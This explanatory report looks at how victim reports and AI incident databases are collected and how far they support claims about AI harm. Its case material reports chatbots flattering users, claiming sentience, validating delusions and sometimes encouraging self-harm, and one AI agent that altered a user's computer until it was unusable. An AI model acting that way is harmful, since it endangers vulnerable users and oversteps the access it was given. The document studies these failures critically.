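# Using self-selected victim reports and incident databases as evidence of AI harm

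## Who collects reports of AI harm, and how a report becomes a database entry

A report of AI harm is anyone's account of an AI system playing a part in an injury, a loss or other damage. The system may be a chatbot, a driverless car, a program that ranks job applicants or a voice-cloning tool. Support groups, campaigners, regulators, journalists and lawyers all collect these reports, and public databases index many of those that reach the news. Legislators, companies and researchers cite these collections when they argue about how dangerous AI systems are. It is hard to judge how well the collections support such arguments, because a case appears in them only if somebody came forward or a reporter went looking, and nobody knows how many similar cases stayed private.

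The most detailed material is about chatbots and mental health. After weeks of long conversations, some people have come to believe that a chatbot is conscious or that it has helped them make a world-changing discovery. Support group members call such an episode a "spiral".

### From a web form to an incident number

A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, became convinced that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily. Brisson found little help, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), so he searched Reddit for posts about similar experiences and invited people to tell their stories on a Google form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around 10 responses, which included six deaths or hospitalisations. This effort grew into the Human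 Line Project, a support and advocacy group whose moderators invite journalists and researchers to meet members willing to talk.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto and one of the group's founding members, believed for some weeks in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He told his story to The New York Times that summer and sued OpenAI in November.

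The last stop is a database. The parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death. Their allegation now has a number in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue to which anyone may submit material: the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists it as Incident 1783, with six reports attached. An incident, in this sense, is a database's entry for one alleged event, and it may rest on many reports. (AIID's editors use the word "report" a little more narrowly, for a source document such as an article or a court filing.)

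An account changes along this route. The affected person or a relative writes it in their own words on a web form. A reporter chooses it from among others and may check it against chat transcripts. A lawyer arranges the facts to support a legal claim, and a database editor then cuts the account to a paragraph and adds "allegedly". The same harm can appear in all four places, so anyone who adds the collections together will count some people several times.

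Press coverage can also bring new people to the support group. A man in upstate New York, whom Michigan Public identifies only as James, was still trying to rescue his chatbot from OpenAI when he read the newspaper article about Brooks. He recognised himself in it, contacted the group and is now one of its moderators.

### The collections and their sizes

By late 2025 the Human Line Project had gathered nearly 250 individual claims of harm, ranging from psychological harm to financial ruin, family breakdown and death, according to Harrison Dupré in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. The project also runs an online support group with about 200 members, but not all of them are victims, since they include relatives and a few mental health professionals and AI researchers. Members who identify as "spiralers" give first-hand reports, while those who identify as "friends and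 family" give second-hand ones. The two groups now have separate channels, partly because relatives found it painful to hear people who had only just emerged from a spiral speak fondly of their chatbots. Moderators also interview newcomers by video call before admitting them, a practice they began after people still in crisis had joined and posted long, often AI-written defences of their beliefs. Clinicians have since analysed a set of the project's reports, which makes this small volunteer effort one of the more influential sources in the field.

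Public registers work similarly but have a broader scope. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, opened its *AI Harms Register* (2026) on 25 March and asks Australians who have experienced harm from AI tools to fill in a form. The group states that its purpose is to campaign for more protections. Its invitation mentions suicides involving chatbots, apps that produce fake nude images and the mining of cultural works for data, so people learn what sort of story belongs there before they fill in the form. It doesn't give the number of submissions, which limits the register's value as a source, because twenty submissions and two thousand would call for quite different responses.

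The Federal Trade Commission, the US federal consumer protection agency, receives complaints about ChatGPT as well as other products. Each complaint is the complainant's own account, even though it is submitted on a government form, and filing one does not mean that anyone has investigated it.

Journalists also collect reports of AI harm, and researchers use cases from the press. The New York Times published a count of ChatGPT-related crises in November 2025. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how researchers at King's College London and their colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports to study how the design of chatbots might feed delusional thinking. Seventeen cases are enough to describe a pattern, but journalists reported them because they were newsworthy, so the research has the same selection bias as the press coverage.

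Lawsuits are the smallest collection but in one respect the best documented, because a court can order a company to hand over its conversation records, which a support group or a newspaper cannot do. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that include dependency, delusions and suicide. A complaint presents one side's case, and the lawyers pick clients whose stories they think can win.

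### Inside the AI Incident Database

The databases are much larger than any of these, and they are further removed from the people harmed. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of a non-profit organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It takes as its models aviation and computer security, where shared records of past failures help prevent new ones. It held just over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), and 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

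The AI Incident Database has kept growing since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new entries between May and July, the last numbered 1618, and by mid-November the database's home page showed an Incident 1828. Editors retire the numbers of duplicates when they merge them, so the actual total is probably around 1,800.

Anyone may submit a report to the database, but few people do. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84 per cent) came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. The other 934 were anonymous. Most contributors told the database's staff that they work passively, sending in articles they happen to read about incidents. Some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover news in other languages. Contributors mainly send news, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Reports therefore typically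 come from regular readers of AI news, and most victims have no direct contact with the database.

AIID defines an incident as an alleged event of harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how editors should apply three of the words in that definition.

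"Alleged" means that the database records what public sources claim, without a judgment on whether each claim is true. Editors add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to titles where the evidence warrants it.

To decide whether an event "implicates" an AI system, an editor applies a rough causal test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If it would have, the editor leaves the event out. The system need not be the only or main cause, and passing the test does not show that the product was defective or that its maker broke the law. The test is easy to apply to a fake video made with AI but very hard to apply to a suicide, where the editor usually has only publicly available articles to go on.

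"Near harm" covers events in which something outside the system prevented the damage. It includes a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own fault and shuts down, because its safeguard worked. The editors put concerns that no event has yet borne out in a separate category, called "issues".

When a submission arrives, the editor first searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new article to it as a further report. This applies to coverage in another newspaper, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, then names the system's developer, whoever deployed it and whoever was harmed. The editor dates the entry by the event if the sources give that date, and uses the publication date only as a last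 resort. If a family sues a year after a death, the editor therefore adds the lawsuit to the entry for the death and keeps the date of the death.

This works well for a car crash and badly for harms that spread out over time or over many people. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the consequences for the families, some of whom lost children to foster care, have no obvious end. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for each family. Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a single product can fail thousands of people in almost identical ways. The database has a category, the variant, for separate incidents that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms,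 but this does not settle how many entries a widespread failure should produce.

Entries differ widely in the scale of harm they describe, but each adds one to the total. In November 2026, for example, Incident 1824 concerned a romance scam ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while Incident 1825 concerned a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

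### The OECD's automatic monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Here software does most of the work that AIID leaves to editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI.
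2. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models then label the individual articles in each cluster, and the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles, favouring outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
5. The system looks up the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them.

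The OECD's definitions also differ from AIID's. The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Neither definition includes the word "alleged", but in practice an allegation is often enough. When the Dutch data company Icecat sued OpenAI over its product database, the monitor filed the case as an incident, with a machine-written note that refers to "claimed economic harm".

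The hazard category includes many entries that are not events in the ordinary sense. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed nine entries dated 2 December, six of which were hazards. One recorded Elon Musk's warning that AI might destroy humanity and listed death as the type of harm. Another recorded a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about fake videos. These are composite entries, which describe a warning, a pattern or a statistic rather than a single event.

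A second peculiarity is that the system stops gathering articles about an event after four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a case that stays in the news for months can be split into several. Suppose a teenager dies in March, the parents sue in September and the company settles the following January. AIID's rules would produce one incident with many reports. The monitor could easily produce three, unless the similarity check in the fifth step catches the repetition. That check evidently misses a good deal, since Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the monitor than in AIID. One entry for 2 December appears to be an example. It records Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025, and it seems to have resurfaced because of news about a Croatian author whose work was among them.

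In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. The total had reached about 16,379 by the middle of OECD's July listings and about 19,565 by early December, when the front page no longer gave separate totals for incidents and hazards. The monitor has therefore grown by roughly 23 entries a day since July. This rate is a little uncertain, because the methodology page gives a daily average of 10 in one place and 30 in another.

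The OECD has six times as many entries as AIID, but much of the difference comes from duplicates, composite entries and looser admission rather than additional harmful events. Agreement between the two collections is not independent confirmation, because both depend largely on the press and probably on many of the same articles. The few laws that oblige companies to report serious AI incidents do not require anyone to publish the reports. A third well-known resource, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, adds even less independent evidence because it uses language models to sort AIID's reports into categories, as *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains. MIT warns that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias in the data.

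AIID is better for reading about particular events, since a person has decided what each entry covers. The monitor is broader and faster, and can find press coverage that no volunteer submitted. Neither independently checks whether the stories are true.

### Counts, rates and the people nobody counted

All of these collections are, or rest on, self-selected samples, which are sets of cases that exist because people chose to come forward, not because anyone drew them from a known population. Brisson, for example, looked for people who had already posted about bad experiences, and his first ten or so responses included six deaths or hospitalisations. That proportion is alarming, but it describes only the people who answered him and doesn't show how common such harm is among ChatGPT users in general. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how someone collected the cases and not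 from how harm occurs.

Estimating risk from reports requires several quantities that the reports do not contain. An invented example with small numbers illustrates them.

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year. This is the exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, and researchers can measure it in users, conversations or, for self-driving cars, miles. Suppose also that one person in every 1,000 has a first psychotic episode in any given year, with or without AI. At this base rate, about 10 of the users would have an episode anyway. If 14 of them do, the count is 14 and the rate is 1.4 per 1,000. If chance played no part, the chatbot might account for the four extra episodes, but no one could tell which four they were.

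A support group will not hear of all 14 episodes. If the probability that an episode reaches the group (its reporting probability) is one half, the group receives seven reports. Even if all seven are sincere and accurate, nobody could work out from them that there were 10,000 users and 14 episodes, or that 10 of those episodes would have happened anyway.

The next year the chatbot has 30,000 users and is somewhat safer, with the rate down to 1.2 per 1,000, or 36 episodes. The group receives 18 reports, more than double its earlier count, although the danger to each user has fallen. If a newspaper story also raises the reporting probability to three quarters, the group receives 27 reports, and the nine additional ones result from publicity rather than additional harm. Epidemiologists call this stimulated reporting. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about real incident data, where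 a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely they use a system and how often it harms them.

The same mistake can also make the risk look too small. OpenAI says that 800 million people use ChatGPT every week. Dividing the Human Line Project's 250 or so claims by that number gives about one in three million, but this doesn't measure risk any more than Brisson's six in ten does. The claims came only from people who had heard of a small Canadian volunteer group and felt able to write to it, and some of those people had used other companies' chatbots.

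## What a single report can establish

Campaigners, lawyers and legislators rarely cite a report of AI harm for its own sake. They usually cite it to argue for a change in how companies build or sell a product. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for example, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They recommended that general-purpose chatbots stop presenting themselves as sentient and stop expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. An argument that runs from somebody's account of harm to a measure like this one needs five premises:

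1. The event happened.
2. The AI system behaved as the report describes.
3. Without the system, the harm would have been absent or milder.
4. Such cases are frequent enough to matter.
5. The proposed measure would reduce them.

A single report is usually good evidence that the event happened. People know whether they lost a job or spent three weeks in hospital, and relatives or records can often confirm it. The report is weaker evidence of what the system did, because few people remember a long conversation accurately, and somebody recovering from psychosis may remember it badly. A relative may be a better witness to when the person's behaviour changed, but a worse one to what the chatbot wrote. The report's account of the cause is an opinion, because nobody observed what would have happened if the person had never opened the app. The report shows that there is at least one case, but not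 how common such cases are. It may suggest which behaviour a company ought to change, but not whether the change would help.

The cause is much harder to establish for some harms than for others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that had remote access to a user's computer and altered its system until the machine was unusable. This rarely happens to a computer without someone or something intervening, so one report with a record of the agent's commands would be enough to establish the cause. Psychosis and suicide often occur without chatbots, so a record of the conversation does not establish that the chatbot caused them.

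### What a chat log proves

An authenticated log largely establishes what the system did. If a company claims that its chatbot always directs suicidal users to help, one genuine transcript in which it failed to do so is enough to refute the claim.

The proof covers only one version of the system after one history of messages, and establishing even that takes some checking. ChatGPT's official export records the model and the time of each message. A PDF does not record the times, and Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nearly half of their participants had used. The export is also a branching tree, because a user who asks for a fresh answer or edits an earlier message starts a new branch. In principle, a user could keep asking for fresh answers until the chatbot agreed with them, then show only the last one. Some messages in the export never appear on the user's screen but can still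 affect the reply.

An investigator needs more than the conversation to find out why a system misbehaved. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about any tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this material because submission is voluntary and much of the material is sensitive.

Volunteered logs give only a minimum number of cases. However many people volunteer them, they cannot show how often a system misbehaves because, as with any other report, we don't know how likely a case is to be reported. If a chatbot with 800 million users drew one in a million into a delusional spiral, 800 people would be affected. At one in a thousand, it would be 800,000. Either number could easily yield 19 volunteers, or 190.

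Selection also distorts rates within a conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed harmful stretches of these logs to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the conversations. Delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3 per cent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original ones. The researchers expected the drop because they had picked those stretches for their harmful behaviour.

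### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues believe theirs is the first in-depth study of chat logs from people who went through delusional spirals. From September 2025 to January 2026, they recruited volunteers through an online survey advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied more logs with the users' consent, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had already investigated. The team then excluded logs that were not in English, were in formats that were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusion.

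The remaining 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant supplied 121,415 of those messages, almost a third, and another supplied only 125.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim that the user's ideas have grand significance. There were too many messages to annotate by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender. A score of 7 or higher (9 for some codes) counted as a match.

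To check the model's work, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The model's errors were mostly false matches. The human majority rejected 116 of the 299 messages in the check that the model had marked as matches.

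More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning here that they affirmed or flattered the user or repeated the user's own ideas. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Of the users' messages, 15.5 per cent expressed delusional thinking. These figures are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest user doesn't dominate them. All 19 logs contain at least one message in which the user expresses romantic interest in the chatbot, and 15 contain five or more.

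The figures for crises need more caution. Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. But only three participants wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, so these percentages largely describe a few people.

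The researchers also left most of the judgments about the chatbot's replies to the model. In the check, human coders accepted only three of the ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating self-harm, so the 9.9 per cent could be well above the true figure. The paper's introduction and a chart report that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, but the main text gives 17 per cent. The lower figure may be a slip, because the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases.

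The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so citing the study as evidence that heavy chatbot use leads to delusions would be circular. The rates describe conversations that had already gone wrong and that somebody was willing to share. They don't show how often chatbots claim sentience in ordinary use. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether harmful conversations contain more flattery than harmless ones. If chatbots flatter nearly everybody, flattery alone cannot explain why these particular people were harmed. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe the 19 cases and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

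The recommendation about romance and sentience rests more on a plausible mechanism than on a measured effect. In the logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both write such messages and stay longer. In the second case, a ban would achieve less than the correlation suggests.

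Even the developer may not know what to change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several changes to the model's training, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem.

### A patient with no earlier psychosis

Clinicians can supply some of what a chat log lacks, including a diagnosis, a medical history and a list of other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such case reports, describes Ms A, a patient at the University of California, San Francisco. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and ADHD, but had never had psychosis or mania.

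She began using GPT-4o after a stretch on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it mundane questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he might have left behind a digital version of himself for her to find, and she spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" him. It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but added that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication.

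The log leaves little doubt about what the chatbot wrote, but the chatbot's part in her illness is much less clear. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, described three possibilities to UCSF (2026). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic, which do not cause the mania. It may set off psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness in someone already susceptible.

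Ms A's second episode offers a rough test. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Three months later she lost sleep again, this time because of air travel, and the delusions about her brother returned. She was now using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Both episodes therefore involved the stimulant and lost sleep, but the chatbot's encouragement was mostly confined to the first.

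This is only weak evidence against the chatbot being the main cause, because the first episode may have left her more vulnerable and supplied the content of the second. The psychiatrists still conclude from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode.

Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That is probably right, but the argument for a safety measure requires only that the harm would have been absent or milder without the chatbot.

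The other factors do not necessarily compete with the chatbot as explanations for Ms A's psychosis. She spent one of her sleepless nights talking to it, and if the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep helped to make her psychotic, then lost sleep was one of the ways the chatbot harmed her. Doctors who assess suspected drug reactions have formal scales for weighing such considerations, but no scale can establish what would have happened to Ms A if she had taken the same medication without using the chatbot.

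The case report shows that someone with no history of psychosis can become psychotic during intense chatbot use. Press accounts had suggested this, but Pierre and colleagues point out that a careful clinical history might have revealed risk factors in those cases too. A statement such as "he had never been ill before" is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a medical record than from a newspaper.

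### How far a report should shift belief

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a piece of evidence as a number. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = earlier odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

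Suppose a man who has recovered from psychosis reports that a chatbot advised him to stop taking his medication. Before hearing from him, an investigator thinks there is one chance in 20 that the chatbot would have given a user like him this advice, which is odds of 1 to 19. There might be a 20 per cent chance that he would report the advice if he received it, and a 2 per cent chance that he would report it if he didn't, because he misremembers, misread an ambiguous reply or made the story up. The likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 2, or 10. The new odds are 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 per cent. His uncorroborated report makes the claim about seven times as probable, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

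Now suppose that he also supplies an official export containing the advice. Perhaps half the people who report truthfully could do this, so if the claim is true, the probability of a report with an export is 10 per cent. If the claim is false, he would have had to forge the export, and the probability of that might be 0.01 per cent. The ratio is now 1,000, so the new odds that the claim is true are 1,000 to 19, or about 98 per cent.

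All these numbers are invented, and the result for the uncorroborated report depends heavily on how common false reports are. If only 0.2 per cent of people in the man's position would make a false report, his word alone would have a ratio of 100 and would raise the probability to 84 per cent. A little evidence suggests that people who come forward tend to be accurate. Moore and colleagues say that journalists' investigations confirmed the events in some of the logs, and that interviews with many of the participants matched their logs. But everybody in that study had a log, so the study provides little evidence about the accuracy of people who have none.

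A log may be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but weak evidence that the chatbot caused the harm. If the man would have stayed well without the chatbot, the probability that the log shows it agreeing with his delusions might be 90 per cent. If he was becoming ill anyway and happened to be talking to a chatbot that agrees with most people, the probability might still be 60 per cent. Finding such agreement in the log would then raise the probability that he would have stayed well without the chatbot by only a modest amount, for example from 50 to 60 per cent.

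Several reports can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Suppose three people report that the same chatbot told them to stop their medication, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10 for the claim that the chatbot gives such advice. If the three know nothing of each other, the ratios multiply to 1,000. But if the second and third came forward after reading a newspaper story about the first, their reports are weaker evidence. Such stimulated reporting brings in more true reports but also more false ones, because readers may reinterpret a vague memory to fit the story. If the probabilities of a true and a false report become 30 per cent and 15 per cent, each later report has a ratio of 2, and the three together have a ratio of 40. Later reports that include authenticated logs keep most of their strength as evidence, because a newspaper story cannot change an old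 conversation, although a reader might deliberately provoke the same reply in a new one.

Published research can overlap in the same way. The King's College London team took its 17 cases from news articles published from April to June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), so its paper does not corroborate those articles. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. The interview project shares many participants with the chat log study. A reader of a newspaper story, the chat log study and the interviews might count the same person three times.

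### Believing people who report harm

Discounting a victim's account can be a mistake that also wrongs the victim. Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but her fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". He fails to learn the truth, and he also wrongs her by not treating her as someone who could know it.

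The objection is especially strong here because many people who report chatbot harms have had delusions. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* describes how Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional, had reactions to a prescribed psychotropic drug during a period of mental distress. Colleagues took Lakeman's reports of these reactions less seriously than they had taken Lakeman's word before. A person who says that a chatbot made their psychosis worse is in much the same position. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that doctors should accept what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to. They add that experienced patients become reluctant to disclose psychotic symptoms because doing so can lead to a diagnosis or detention. Some people harmed by chatbots presumably stay silent for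 the same reason.

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, reply that critics of psychiatry often assume prejudice without showing it. They discuss a young man who told psychiatric staff that he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The staff took this for a delusion, but it was true. They may have made an honest mistake, which Fricker does not count as testimonial injustice. Nielsen and colleagues also note that some patients are less able to give testimony, for example during psychosis or delirium.

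Much of this dispute can be set aside for reports of AI harm, because Fricker's own standard is that hearers should match credibility to the evidence. If the evidence supports a likelihood ratio of 10 for the man's report about his medication, an investigator who treats the report as worthless because the man has been psychotic makes the mistake Fricker describes. Using the ratio of 10 and remaining unsure is consistent with her standard.

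It is also possible to believe a person's account of their experience without accepting their explanation of its cause. A woman who says she thought her chatbot was alive, stopped sleeping and lost her marriage is the best authority on what she believed and did. But she has no special knowledge of what would have happened if she had never opened the app, and neither does her psychiatrist or the company. She also cannot know how many other users have had the same experience. Doubting these points does not question her honesty, since even a perfectly reliable witness could not settle them. The same limits apply to a user who says a chatbot saved their life.

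Preferring logs can also be unfair. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* argues that psychiatry gives data too much weight compared with patients' own experience. A log is the better record of what the chatbot wrote, but much of the harm happens elsewhere. Some of Yang and colleagues' interviewees described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, which may not appear in a transcript. Someone who deleted the conversations out of embarrassment has weaker evidence but is not less truthful because of it.

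## How cases are selected before anyone counts them

Several things have to happen before a harm becomes a database entry, and they happen much more often for some harms than for others. For example, someone harmed in an embarrassing conversation may delete it and never tell anyone, and then no collection will include that harm.

### Six filters

A harm has to pass six filters to become an entry:

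1. Detection: somebody notices the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody connects it with an AI system.
3. Recording: somebody keeps evidence of it, such as a chat log, a medical note or a screenshot.
4. Disclosure: somebody tells an outsider, such as a reporter, a lawyer or a support group.
5. Capture: the database's contributors or software pick up the account.
6. Fit: the account meets the database's definition of an incident.

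Each filter has a pass rate, which is the share of harms that get through it out of those that reach it. Multiplying the six pass rates gives the reporting probability:

reporting probability = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × fit

Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 1,000 acute harms, such as crashes and psychiatric emergencies, and 1,000 slow ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill at work. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everything the database captures fits its definition. With these invented pass rates, the harms thin out as follows:

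| Filter | Acute harms: pass rate | Acute harms left | Slow harms: pass rate | Slow harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 720 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 648 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 324 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 162 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fit | 1 | 162 | 1 | 0.6 |

Acute and slow harms are equally common in this example, but the database ends up with 162 acute harms and, on average, fewer than one slow harm. A reader would conclude that slow harms hardly ever happen. Each filter lets through acute harms at no more than five times the rate of slow ones, but together the filters let them through at 270 times the rate.

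A better reporting form would correct only part of this. If everyone with evidence of a harm disclosed it and the database captured every disclosure, it would contain 648 acute harms and 30 slow ones. The other 970 slow harms would still be missing because nobody noticed them, nobody blamed an AI system, or nobody kept evidence.

The order in the model can vary, since a reporter may discover an AI system's part in a harm before the victim does. The model covers only harms that go uncounted, but mistaken attribution adds cases that don't belong. Somebody may blame a chatbot for an illness they would have had anyway, so a count can be too high as well as too low.

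There is some evidence about individual filters. Companies, for example, disclose very little. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since then had one. They also found that the most prolific submitters are or were the database's own editors, so its contents depend heavily on what a few people read. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built on news tend to overrepresent acute, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent chronic or diffuse ones.

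Legal definitions can be very narrow. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, require only a few leading developers to file reports, and only about catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither law would require a report about a man whose marriage ends after months of chatbot use.

### 185 reports to a support group

As well as receiving reports, the Human Line Project's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of chatbot harm and send questionnaires to victims or their relatives and friends, according to Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Anyone they find this way has already passed three of the filters, by noticing a harm, blaming a chatbot and telling strangers about it. Patriquin writes that Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people and received ten responses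 in the first week, but doesn't say how many had gone out by then, so it is unclear how many people ignored the first appeal.

The project was also meant to compel regulation. Brisson decided that collecting evidence of harm would be the best way to do that, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. This means that nobody was looking for users who had long, strange conversations and came to no harm, though it does not make the reports untrue.

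Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, started with the 237 responses that the project's web form received between August 2025 and February 2026, of which 137 were first-hand and 100 second-hand. They then removed blank responses, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which reduced the first-hand reports by 31 per cent, to 95, but the second-hand reports by only 10 per cent, to 90. Of the second-hand reports, 40 came from parents, siblings or children of the affected person and 27 from partners.

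Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and marked each item as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The published percentages count only items marked as present, so a report that doesn't mention sleep counts the same as one that says the person slept well.

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1 per cent), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0 per cent and job loss in 16.8 per cent. Thirty-nine people were hospitalised, 16 of them involuntarily, and four died by suicide. Only eight reports described a recovery, while 30 described continuing symptoms.

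These totals combine two very different sets of reports. The table below compares them on several items and gives the raters' agreement (kappa) before the third rater stepped in.

| Item | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | not given |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 0.58 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 0.57 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 0.35 |
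| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | 0.44 |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0.74 |

The reports in the two columns are not matched by episode, so the columns may differ because the cases differed, because the reporters could see different things, or because the forms prompted different answers.

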